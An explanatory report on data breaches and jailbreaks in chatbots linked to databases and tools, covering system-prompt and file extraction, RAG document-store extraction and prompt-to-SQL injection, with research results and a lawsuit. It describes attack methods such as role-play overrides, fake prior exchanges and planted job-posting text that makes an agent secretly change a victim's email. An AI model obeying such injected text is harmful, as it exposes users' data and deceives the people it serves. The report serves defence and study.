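# Jailbreaks and data breaches in systems that connect language models to databases and tools

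## How a chatbot comes to hold access to private data

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. On its own it can only produce text. Companies connect it to their databases and internal tools so that a customer can ask a chatbot where a parcel is, or a manager can ask an assistant for last quarter's sales, and get an answer drawn from live records. The connected model has whatever access the company has given it. A person who gets the model to break its rules, or who successfully impersonates someone else, can use that access to obtain other people's personal data or the company's intellectual property.

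Attacking these systems often takes little technical skill. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) presents eleven attacks on real products, partly to show that the attackers needed no sophisticated tools. Such attacks are possible because of how developers build these systems, which is easiest to see by following one question from the customer's keyboard to the database and back.

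### From the question to the database

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot where order 4417 is and whether the shop can send it to a new address.

The shop's application, which is ordinary software, adds other text to that line before sending it to the model. The system prompt comes first, with the developer's standing instructions on what the assistant is for, how returns work, and what it must never do. The application also adds a description of each tool the model may use. It may also add text that a search step picked out as relevant, such as a help page or the notes from the customer's last complaint. It joins all of this into one long sequence of tokens, which is the model's only input.

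Labels in the token sequence mark which text came from the developer, the user or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the labels carry an intended ranking, in which the system prompt outranks the user and text from a tool serves as information, not instructions. But the labels are only more tokens, and nothing forces the model to follow them. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigned to a piece of text. The training passages were identical except for their labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then put text that sounded like a user under the label for tool output. If the label determined the role, the classifiers should have given "user" almost no probability, but in three models they gave it between 79 and 88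 percent. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secrets, the attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. This is a correlation, though the confusion was measurable before the model had written any tokens.

In the shop example, the model responds to the sequence with a tool call, a structured request such as `get_order(4417)`. The call is still text, and the model has no connection to the database. The application recognises the request and runs a function that a programmer wrote. That function logs in to the database with a stored credential, fetches the record and adds it to the end of the sequence. The model may then write another call, to change the address, or the reply that the customer sees.

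An agent is a model that makes several tool calls in a row to complete a task. Developers once wrote a separate connection for every tool, but many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to databases and other tools. Some systems also let the model write database queries in SQL, the standard database language. This allows prompt-to-SQL injection, where a prompt makes the model write a harmful query.

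This arrangement is common enough that researchers test models on simulations of it. *τ-bench* (2024) simulates customer service at an airline and a shop. The agent can read or change the database only through a set of tools and is given a written policy to follow, while a second model plays the customer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the same test and lists policy violations among the failures that arise naturally in such work. *J-tau* (October 2026) is a Japanese version with the same design.

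### Rules in text and rules in code

In *τ-bench*, the tools' code enforces some rules, while others appear only in the written policy. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. The airline's policy bases the free baggage allowance on membership status and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters. A passenger who persuaded the agent to enter too few paid bags would get the extra bags free without triggering an error.

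The same choice arises twice for private data, because access depends on both authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorization, which determines what that person may see or do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines the two words in much the same way.

The shop authenticates customers in code if they sign in with a password before the chat opens and the application keeps their identity on record for the rest of the session. It authenticates them in text if the system prompt has an instruction to ask for a name and postcode and to proceed if they look right. Authorization is in code if `get_order` looks up who placed order 4417, compares that with the signed-in customer, and returns an error if they differ. It is in text if `get_order` returns any order requested and only a sentence in the system prompt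 forbids discussing other people's orders.

A shop can get one of these right and the other wrong. If the login is flawless but the function accepts any order number, a signed-in customer can ask about order 4418 even if it belongs to someone else. The opposite mistake is easier to miss. The function may require the order to match an email address, but if the model takes that address from the conversation, the check shows only that the customer typed an address the shop has on file, not that the address is theirs. The Meta account takeovers of 2026 resulted from a failure to establish identity.

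Writing a rule clearly into the system prompt helps, and most customers never test it, but nobody can yet prove that a model will always enforce it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a guard that correctly refuses 99 percent of unauthorized requests leaves 1 percent for an attacker to exploit. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once in a hundred attempts, and about a 95 percent chance in three hundred. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer, while an alert operator may notice the failures and shut the attacker out. Programmers can also forget a check, but a missing check in code fails the same way every time, so a tester can find it and close the gap.

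Security engineers therefore look for privilege boundaries, the points where software checks rights before letting a request through. The shop could have one between the model and the tool, another inside the tool, and another at the database. The labels in the model's token sequence resemble a privilege boundary, but no software checks rights there.

### The service account and the confused deputy

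The credential in the shop's tool belongs to a service account, a login for software rather than a person. Service accounts often have broad rights, and a chatbot's account needs them because one assistant serves every customer, so its login has to be able to read every customer's orders. The database receives the same login whoever is chatting. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) observe that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires, so a misdirected agent can reach far more than the current request calls for.

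The standard safeguard is least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the access its task needs. A shop's parcel-tracking assistant, for example, can read delivery status but not card numbers. Saltzer and Schroeder made the rule one of their design principles in 1975. Saltzer (1973) had already credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency in a note on the Multics operating system, *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*.

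Limiting permissions to what a task needs is harder for a general-purpose agent than for a program with one fixed job. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a developer who asks a browser agent to post a comment on a numbered issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box, but no one could have known this before the developer typed the request. If the developer next asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions the agent needs change, and by then it has read text from the page that a stranger may have written.

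Even a service account with minimal permissions leaves the shop with a problem, because a chatbot that tracks parcels for every customer needs access to every customer's parcels. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes this kind of problem with a story from Tymshare, a computing company whose customers shared one machine. A compiler, the program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer who had learned the billing file's name entered that. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

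The compiler acted within its permissions. It had authority from both the company and the customer, but no way to indicate which it was using. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate rights on behalf of a person who lacks them. The chatbot is in the same position because the shop gives it the right to read all orders, but its requests come from whoever is typing. The call `get_order(4418)` does not record on whose authority the model wrote it.

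Hardy considered adding a check for the name of the billing file, but rejected it because other files were sensitive too. A system prompt that lists forbidden topics has the same weakness. Tymshare then let the compiler choose explicitly between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use a capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a thing and grants the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for the customer's own file, and the compiler would have no other way to write the output. For the shop, the equivalent is a tool that receives from the application, at the start of the session, a right to this customer's orders and no others, so the model cannot choose whose orders to read.

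*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The article mainly disputes the comparison many engineers make between prompt injection and SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and a careless program runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep a user's input separate from the command so that the database can never run the input as a command. The same separation isn't possible inside a model, which does not distinguish commands from data and only predicts the next token. The article concludes that the flaw may never go away and that designers should plan for the worst case, in which an attacker can do anything that direct access to the model's tools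 would allow.

That sounds more pessimistic than Hardy's position, but the two are compatible. Nobody knows how to guarantee that the model will never write the wrong tool call, but a tool that holds only the customer's own rights will refuse it anyway.

### Row-level security

The check can also go deeper, into the database. Row-level security is a database feature that shows each login only the rows it is permitted to see. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a page from the manual of a widely used open-source database, has an example that needs little change to fit a table of customers:

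```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_record ON customers
    USING (login_name = current_user);
```

The first command turns on row-level security. Without a policy, ordinary logins would then see no rows. The policy allows access only to rows whose `login_name` matches the login running the query. PostgreSQL applies this test to each row before the query's own conditions, except that certain functions known not to leak data may run first. A query for every customer in the table therefore returns only one, regardless of who wrote the query or what anyone typed to a model beforehand.

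If the chatbot always connects through one service account, say `support_bot`, then `current_user` is `support_bot` in every conversation. A policy that matches rows to the customer's login then finds no matches, and the assistant can see nothing. The developer must either pass the real customer's identity through to the database or write a looser policy for the bot, which again gives it access to other customers' data. Superusers and roles with a special bypass attribute always skip the policies. Table owners also skip them by default, so even a correct policy may give no protection if the assistant connects through the login that created the tables.

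Row-level security can restrict which rows a model reads, but not what the model does with them. A model that is allowed to read a record can still repeat it to the wrong person without violating the policy.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its training or its developer's instructions forbid. In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override the developer's. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. In the shop, a stranger could hide instructions in a complaint that an employee's assistant, which has staff access, later summarises.

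Direct and indirect injections differ in how the data gets out. Someone who types a direct injection reads the answer in their own chat window. Someone who plants an indirect injection is not in the conversation, so they need a way to move the data to a place they can read, which is called exfiltration. In one flaw that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, a message with hidden instructions caused Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to find private data and encode it into a harmless-looking link, which delivered the data to the attacker when the user clicked. Giving the assistant only its user's rights would not have prevented this, because the user was entitled to the data and the attacker was using the user's access.

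People use the terms "jailbreak" and "direct prompt injection" inconsistently. Suppose the system prompt forbids giving out another customer's address, and a customer types something that gets the chatbot to do it anyway. People call this both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection, and it fits both definitions above.

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection", has complained that people use the term when they are talking about jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). In Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection requires a developer's trusted prompt to be joined to untrusted input. By these definitions, the customer has carried out a prompt injection but not a jailbreak. Others define the terms differently. According to SC Media, OWASP,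 a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, linked prompt injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023 and by 2025 was distinguishing more clearly between direct and indirect injection. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts its author's change of mind after a discussion in which Willison took part. Ye and colleagues classify user messages that imitate a system prompt as "chat jailbreaks", count them as prompt injections too, and describe jailbreaking as the broader category.

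Whether an incident report calls a failure a jailbreak or a data breach, it helps to ask whose rule the model broke. A model can learn in training to refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe, because the recipe is dangerous whoever asks for it. But whether it should read out an address depends on who is asking, and a legitimate request may be worded identically to one that would breach someone's privacy. Safety training is much less effective in such cases because the conversation may not contain the fact about the requester that determines the right answer.

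### What counts as a breach

A data breach here is any disclosure of data to someone not entitled to it, whether or not anyone broke into a server. Lahjouji and Colaco apply this definition to the simplest case, in which the agent states sensitive data in its answer to a party with no right to it. Often nothing looks like a break-in, because the credential was valid, the query was well formed, and the database log shows routine activity by the service account.

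Data can escape through a chatbot's final answer, but Lahjouji and Colaco also count the queries an agent writes, the rows it retrieves along the way, the arguments it passes to other tools and the notes it saves for later sessions. An outsider with access to any of these channels might read the data there. The structure of a database can be sensitive too, because the names of its tables and columns reveal what a company records about people. A chatbot can also disclose private information without quoting a record, for example by confirming that a certain person has an account.

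Some events reported as AI data breaches have other causes and fall outside the subject of this report. Criminals use models to hack third parties, whose own systems may contain no model. This may be what happened in the Spanish case described in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026), where an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and then accessed personal data. Agents also sometimes intrude on systems without anyone asking them to, in which case no attacker has manipulated the model. Faulty AI-written code can also leak data when no model is running. In Singapore, poorly tested AI-generated code exposed more than 95,000 customer emails, according to *Singapore's First AI Data Breach Exposes 95,000 Emails* (Jungco, 2026).

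## Extracting hidden instructions and uploaded files (from 2022)

The first secrets that people extracted from chatbots belonged to the developers. System prompts began to leak in 2022, before many chatbots had access to customer records. By 2023, users were also extracting files that developers had uploaded for their chatbots to consult. Companies often regard both as intellectual property because a competitor could use them to copy much of the product.

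A model can repeat its system prompt because the prompt is part of the text it is continuing. Developers rely on this ability. For example, a shop's chatbot should quote the returns policy when a customer asks about returns, and that policy may be in the system prompt. To keep the rest of the prompt private, a developer typically adds a sentence telling the model not to reveal it, but this rule is also only text, and no code enforces it.

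### Bing Chat

Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, had a sentence of this kind. In February 2023, shortly after Microsoft announced the product, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got it to disclose its instructions. Willison (2023) published an extract that includes the chatbot's internal name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing that name. Under another rule, Sydney must decline any request for its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

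Models can invent plausible text, so Liu's list might have been invented. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, then obtained the same list by posing as a developer at OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model. A report in the AI Incident Database treats this as independent confirmation. It is good evidence, because a model inventing rules would be unlikely to produce the same ones in response to a different approach. Bing Chat could not check von Hagen's claim to be a developer, but the false identity may not have been necessary, since Liu had already obtained the rules by another method.

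Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, confirmed that the rules were genuine and described them as part of an evolving list of controls, according to The Verge's *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules*. A day after the leak, Liu's original prompt no longer worked, but a different one did, according to MSPoweruser's *New Bing discloses alias 'Sydney,' other original directives after prompt injection attack*. The leak did little damage because the rules covered matters such as tone, copyright and offensive jokes, and knowing them gave nobody access to anyone's data.

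### Customised versions of ChatGPT

In November 2023 OpenAI began letting people build their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, by writing instructions and optionally uploading files. Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, tested 216 of them, 16 made by OpenAI and 200 by other people. Their tool first queried OpenAI's programming interface, which at the time returned details hidden from ordinary users, including the names and sizes of uploaded files. The researchers then picked a prompt to suit each GPT. If it had a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs, they could ask it to convert a named file to another format and provide a download link. They allowed up to three attempts per attack.

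The researchers obtained the instructions of 210 GPTs, or 97.2 percent, and files from all 24 that had any. All six failures were among the 96 GPTs without a code interpreter. The sample for files was small, and the leaked copies were not always complete. In one example, the GPT offered only the first 50 lines of a long file. Still, the researchers had used simple prompts, and some of the instructions they extracted explicitly forbade disclosure.

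To test such sentences, four of the researchers attacked GPTs carrying a popular defensive prompt, with ten attempts each. All four extracted the system prompt when the GPT had a code interpreter. The defensive prompt made extraction harder when the GPT had no interpreter, and only one researcher succeeded, on the ninth attempt. It did not protect the uploaded files, which all four obtained with or without the interpreter. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that files, unlike databases, usually have no access rules of their own, so an agent that can open a file can read all of it.

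OpenAI stopped its programming interface from giving out the file details after Yu and colleagues reported the problem. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025) describes two further studies of file extraction. One reported a 41.2 percent success rate on 1,000 GPTs, but it used different attacks and a different sample, so the lower rate does not show that GPTs had become safer. In the other, an access control on OpenAI's platform mostly kept researchers from downloading the original files, but they could still get the model to repeat the contents in conversation.

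Developers have since trained models to prioritise the system prompt over the user's message, but this has not made system prompts reliably confidential. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent try to extract the system prompts of 41 commercial models by questioning them. The agent chose from 28 techniques, including role play, translation and appeals to authority, and increasingly favoured those that had worked on the model it was questioning. It had 20 attempts per model, and the researchers counted the extraction as successful on all 41.

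However, the researchers could not compare most of the extracted prompts with the originals. They counted an extraction as successful if a model gave similar answers when the agent repeated a technique and when it switched to another. The same reasoning made von Hagen's confirmation persuasive, but it is weaker here because the test looked for similar meaning, and a model might consistently describe habits from its training as if they were written instructions. Another reason for caution is that about 27 percent of the models named the wrong company as their developer. The researchers checked only one extracted prompt, from Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, against text recovered from a product's software. It scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match.

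Zheng and colleagues also ran a controlled test on four models, using prompts they knew. Instructing the models not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of the extracted text by only 6.0 percent, while a longer defence that described known types of attack reduced it by 18.4 percent.

### Drawing out a document store piece by piece

A company may have far more documents than fit in a model's input. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software splits the documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software converts it too, finds the few passages with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the model's input. This is the search step in the shop example.

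One answer can therefore expose only a few passages, so an attacker who wants the whole store has to ask many questions that retrieve different parts of it. A typical attack message combines a question on some topic, which steers the search, with an instruction to repeat whatever the search found.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this attack in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, first on systems they had built from openly available models and 1,165 recent Wikipedia articles. All the models repeated retrieved text to some degree, and the most vulnerable copied it almost word for word. They then tested 25 GPTs from OpenAI's store, in fields such as law, finance and medicine. The simple version of the attack failed, but one that asked the GPT to run its file-search function and print the result worked on all 25. Seventeen leaked text after one query and the other eight after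 two, at about 750 words per query.

The next experiment measured how much of a store an attacker could rebuild. The researchers asked a GPT based on the Harry Potter novels to write 100 questions covering the first book, then used each question as the steering part of an attack. After removing duplicates, they had 41.73 percent of the book's 77,000 words. They did the same with a GPT they had made from the Wikipedia articles, which held about 1,569,000 words, and recovered 3.22 percent. Although this was a smaller share, it was more text, roughly 50,000 words compared with about 32,000 from the novel. The novel may also have been in the model's training data, which could have made it easier to copy.

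Qi and colleagues tested defences on one of the open models. Without defences, the attack reconstructed 88.9 percent of the text by their measure. Telling the model not to repeat anything from its context lowered this to 87.6 percent. Changing how the model handles text position, so that it processed the documents and the user's question together but separately from the system prompt, alone lowered it to 58.0 percent. Using both defences lowered it to 52.3 percent.

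More capable models have not solved the problem. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, compared six attacks across fourteen models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 200 queries per attack. They found that total leakage is close to the product of two rates: how much new material the questions retrieve, and how often the model obeys the instruction to repeat it. In one test on GPT-5.1 with a store of emails from the energy company Enron, an attack retrieved 87.0 percent of the most that 200 queries could have reached, and the model leaked text in response to 84.5 percent of them. Multiplying these gives 73.5 percent, and the measured leakage was 69.5 percent. (These are shares of what 200 queries could yield, not of the whole store.)

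Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more, which makes sense if the second rate depends on that ability. But results varied greatly by model and attack. On the Enron emails, the most successful attack reached 88.3 percent with Gemini 3 Flash but only 6.8 percent with DeepSeek-V3, where a different attack reached 64.4 percent. A developer who tests a system against one known attack could easily mistake it for a safe one.

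All these attacks include an instruction to repeat text, which a model could be trained to refuse or a filter could catch. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack without that instruction. Its software asks only questions that an ordinary user might ask, and maps the facts in the answers to look for gaps. If a technical support assistant has revealed the fixes for two faults but not for a third, the software asks about the third. On stores of 1,000 documents, 1,000 questions made the system retrieve 66.8 percent of the documents on average. When the assistant ran on GPT-4o mini, an older attack with an overt instruction extracted nothing, while the ordinary questions reached between 46.5 and 79.9 percent of the documents.

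The attack is also cheap. Yao and colleagues needed between 568 and 4,040 questions to reach 70 percent of a store. At the price they quote for one commercial search service, $20 per 1,000 requests, that would cost about $11 to $81.

An attack that reaches a document in this way may not copy much of it, since the answer may use only a sentence or two. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) makes this objection to an earlier attack of the same type, whose output was much less faithful to the original documents than that of attacks designed to reconstruct them. Yao and colleagues built a rival assistant from the answers they had collected, and it answered between 38 and 53 percent of test questions and declined the rest. An attacker would therefore not get a licensed textbook word for word, but might get a good part of the information in a troubleshooting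 guide.

Attackers can also extract images from data stores. In *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), an attacker with no credentials and no prior access to the data reached up to 40 percent of a store of 2,500 radiology images through a public interface. The attack recovered several hundred exact copies of images or document scans, though each new batch of queries added less than the last.

Companies have few good defences. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* cites a 2024 finding that summarising the retrieved passages before the model sees them halves the success of extraction, while reordering them by relevance barely helps. Yao and colleagues found that their attack's coverage did not fall when a second model rewrote each question before the search. Such rewriting can strip out unsafe instructions, but their questions contained none.

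### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

In February 2025 OpenEvidence sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and its co-founder Louis Mullie in a Massachusetts court over a system prompt. OpenEvidence runs a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from medical literature. According to its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), Mullie registered in September 2024 with the National Provider Identifier of a medical professional in Florida. The US government assigns these ten-digit numbers to healthcare providers. Entering one on OpenEvidence's site gave unlimited use, while the general public got two questions a week.

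OpenEvidence alleged that in November 2024 Mullie used dozens of prompt injections to ask the chatbot for its instructions, attaching many of them to medical questions. One message read "Haha pwned!!", a phrase used in articles about prompt injection, including one from September 2022 that the company cited. OpenEvidence called its system prompt a "crown jewel" and claimed theft of trade secrets, computer fraud, circumvention of copyright protection, breach of contract and unfair competition. But it quoted no reply containing the prompt, and alleged only "on information and belief" that Pathway had obtained some or all of it.

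Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed in June, focused on this gap. It described a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept answering that the question was outside its scope. Pathway's lawyers argued that misappropriation requires acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, so a failed attempt does not count. They added that OpenEvidence had never identified what in its prompt was secret, and that some leading companies, such as Anthropic, publish their prompts. On the false registration, they replied that Mullie, a Canadian doctor, had no such number and had otherwise used his real name. They also said that anyone could have typed the same messages without an account, and that OpenEvidence staff had used invalid numbers to get into Pathway's product.

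The court never decided these questions. OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October 2025, after Pathway was bought by Doximity, another company OpenEvidence was suing (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It withdrew without prejudice, which left it free to sue again, and said it would pursue the allegations in the Doximity case instead. Doximity had already asked the court to dismiss that case, accusing OpenEvidence of using the courts to stifle competition, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) gives no terms.

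Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* treats the main legal issue as still open. US law does not protect information that others can readily ascertain by proper means, and no judge in the Pathway case decided whether questioning a chatbot is a proper means. OpenEvidence could reasonably argue that it kept its prompt secret, since only a handful of employees could see it. But according to its own complaint, a chatbot's system prompt goes to the model with each user's message. The company restricted access among its staff but relied on the model's training to withhold the same text from everyone else.

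### If the prompt holds no secrets

Many security specialists would say that OpenEvidence was protecting the wrong thing. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. They should keep passwords and database credentials where the model cannot read them, and have ordinary software check permissions. In one of its examples, a bank's system prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. An attacker who learns of the limit can try to talk the model out of it if only the prompt enforces it, but cannot exceed it if the payment software does. OWASP adds that hiding the prompt's exact wording achieves little, because attackers can work out many of the rules from the chatbot's responses.

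This is sound advice for credentials and permissions, and following it would make most leaks of system prompts harmless to customers. It helps less when a company's prompt is valuable because of the work that went into it. Those instructions only work if they are in the model's input, so the company can only make them harder to extract or accept that competitors may read them.

Document stores are a bigger problem, because the model has to read the documents to answer. Where users have different rights, software can check those rights before the search and leave out documents the user may not see. But a support assistant may be meant to answer any customer's question about any product, in which case all thousand of Yao and colleagues' questions would be permitted. The company can limit how many questions each account may ask. A thousand questions would take almost ten years at the two a week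 that OpenEvidence allowed the general public. But doctors could hardly work under that limit, and an attacker can open more accounts.

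## Chatbots that write their own database queries (from 2023)

By 2023, developers were letting language models write database queries in SQL so that people could ask about a company's records in ordinary English. An attacker needs many questions to copy a document store, but one short query can return an entire database table.

The shop's `get_order` function can look up only one order at a time, because a programmer wrote its query in advance. A model that writes SQL can answer questions no programmer foresaw, such as which customers bought a tent last month but no sleeping bag. It can also write a query for every customer's address, and the database will return them if the chatbot's login has permission to read that table.

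### From question to query to answer

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed study of prompt-to-SQL injection. It covers LangChain, an open-source framework that passes text between an application, a model and a database, and lets developers add a chatbot with a few lines of code. A longer version for a 2025 software engineering conference, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues), adds a second framework, LlamaIndex, and attacks on five existing applications.

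In their example, a user of a job board asks its chatbot for the five highest-paying jobs in London. LangChain handles the question in three steps.

First, it fills in a template and sends it to the model. The template opens by telling the model that it is an expert in PostgreSQL. It lists the database's tables and columns, sets out labelled fields for a question, a query, a result and an answer, and ends with the user's question. The model continues the text by filling in the query field with something like this:

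```sql
SELECT title, salary
FROM job_postings
WHERE location = 'London'
ORDER BY salary DESC
LIMIT 5;
```

LangChain stops the model as soon as it reaches the label for the result field. Otherwise, the model would fill in the remaining fields too and make up the results.

Second, LangChain copies the query from the model's text and runs it on the database with the application's login. In the standard set-up, no software checks whether the person asking is allowed to see the data.

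Third, LangChain adds the returned rows to the end of the text and sends everything to the model again. Only the answer field is now left to fill, so the model writes a reply listing the five jobs.

LangChain calls this arrangement an SQL chain, which allows one query per question. LangChain also offers an SQL agent, which can run several queries and use the result of one to write the next.

An attacker can attempt a direct prompt injection in the first step, when the user's words enter the model's input. Text stored in the database enters the input in the third step, so a stranger who can add a record, such as a job advertisement, can attempt an indirect injection.

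Parameterised queries do not help with either, because the model writes the whole command and there is no fixed part to protect. Pedro and colleagues point out that conventional tools for cleaning up SQL input also can't flag the attack. The query is ordinary, valid SQL and is harmful because of who asked for it.

### Seven attacks on a test application

Pedro and colleagues built the job board themselves. Its database had a table of job postings and a table of users, with each person's ID, name, description, email address and phone number. The chatbot's login allowed it to read every table and run any kind of SQL statement. This is the most extreme form of over-privileged service account, so the experiment measured how well the model and its prompt could protect the data on their own.

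The researchers assumed an attacker who had only a web browser and did not know the application's code or the names of its tables. The attacker could easily find the names, because LangChain puts them in the model's input and neither framework had any measure to stop the model from repeating them. The attacker could then choose a target query and keep rewording the request until the model produced it.

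They selected seven attacks as examples and ran each one 20 times on an early version of GPT-3.5.

| Attack | Route | SQL chain | SQL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the users table | Chat, default prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Change a user's record | Chat, default prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Copy out the users table | Chat, default prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the users table despite a rule against changes | Chat, restricted prompt | 100% | 100% |
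| Read another user's data despite a rule against it | Chat, restricted prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Make the chatbot report that there are no jobs | Text planted in a job description | 100% | 60% |
| Replace a victim's email address | Text planted in the database | Not possible | 100% |

The first three attacks used LangChain's default prompt and plain requests. Asking for the contents of the users table returned them every time. One rule in the default template resembled a safeguard. It told the model never to query all of a table's columns, only the ones it needed for its answer. The model needed all five columns to answer a request for the whole table, so it listed them by name in its query.

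For the fourth attack, the researchers added a rule to the prompt forbidding any statement that would change the database. An instruction to ignore the rules and delete the table failed on its own, but it worked once they also told the model to play an assistant with permission to run any SQL. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), a magazine article on the same research, describes a more elaborate version that exploits the template's format. The attacker's message includes a fake record, in the template's own fields, of an earlier exchange in which the model deleted the table. The attacker then repeats the request, and the model tends to continue the pattern with a real query.

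The 100 percent figures show that a successful prompt works reliably, but they are little evidence of how hard it is to find one. For each figure, the researchers ran one prompt 20 times after finding that it worked, at a setting that makes the model's output almost the same on every run. (The preprint reports identical rates from 30 runs each on an older version of LangChain.) A better guide to the difficulty is a set of 361 attack prompts that the researchers later collected against the same application, of which 75 worked, or about one in five. Even at that rate, someone typing prompts into a chat window would soon find one that worked.

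### Why the correct user ID did not help

The fifth attack matters most for privacy. The researchers added a rule to the prompt that queries must return only the current user's data. They also changed LangChain to insert the signed-in user's ID. The application had already established this identity, so the model did not have to rely on anyone's claim about it.

The rule stopped some attacks. But when the attacker claimed to be user 2 and asked for their own email address, the model wrote a query for user 2's address and LangChain ran it. The attacker did not need a password, a stolen session or any knowledge of SQL.

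Suppose the attacker had signed in as user 5. In the terms of the shop example, the application handled authentication in code but left authorization to the text of the prompt. It used the number 5 only by inserting it into the prompt, which also contained the attacker's claim to be someone else. The model wrote 2 in the query instead, and LangChain ran the query without any check of that number against the session. The query ran under the application's database login, which could read every row.

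A developer might improve the prompt, perhaps by adding examples of false claims and instructions to reject them. Pedro and colleagues accept that a stricter prompt would resist more attacks. But they know of no way to write one that is provably secure against every input, and an attacker can keep trying new inputs.

### Text planted in the job board's records

The attacker carried out the last two attacks through job postings, without messaging the chatbot. Anyone could post a job, and the description went into the database, where the chatbot would read it while answering other people.

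In the simpler attack, the description in a planted job advertisement contained the template's own label for the answer field, followed by an instruction to answer that there were no job postings. When another user asked about jobs, a harmless query returned the planted text along with the real advertisements. The SQL chain then gave the false answer in all 20 runs. The agent gave it in 60 percent of runs, and in the rest it either left out the planted advertisement or listed it with the others.

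This attack disrupts the service without exposing anyone's data, but the other could lead to an account takeover. The planted text told an SQL agent to replace a victim's email address with the attacker's, then run a second query to answer the user's original question so that the user would notice nothing. The attacker could then request a reset of the victim's password and receive the link. An SQL chain is immune to this attack because it runs only one query, and has already run it by the time it reads the planted text.

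### Other models and existing applications

Pedro and colleagues next tried the attacks on seven models: a later version of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and the openly available Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. They skipped the three attacks on the default prompt because that prompt had no rule against them.

All four remaining attacks worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna. On PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the planted text changed the victim's email address, but the model then revealed the attack in its answer or kept repeating the change without answering. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty with complicated instructions, not to recognition of the attack. Guanaco and Tulu were too unreliable to work as agents, but the two direct attacks worked on both models when they were used in an SQL chain.

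GPT-4 was the most resistant model, and attacking it took more complex prompts. *Words Become SQL* advises developers not to depend on this resistance, because it did not stop a determined attacker.

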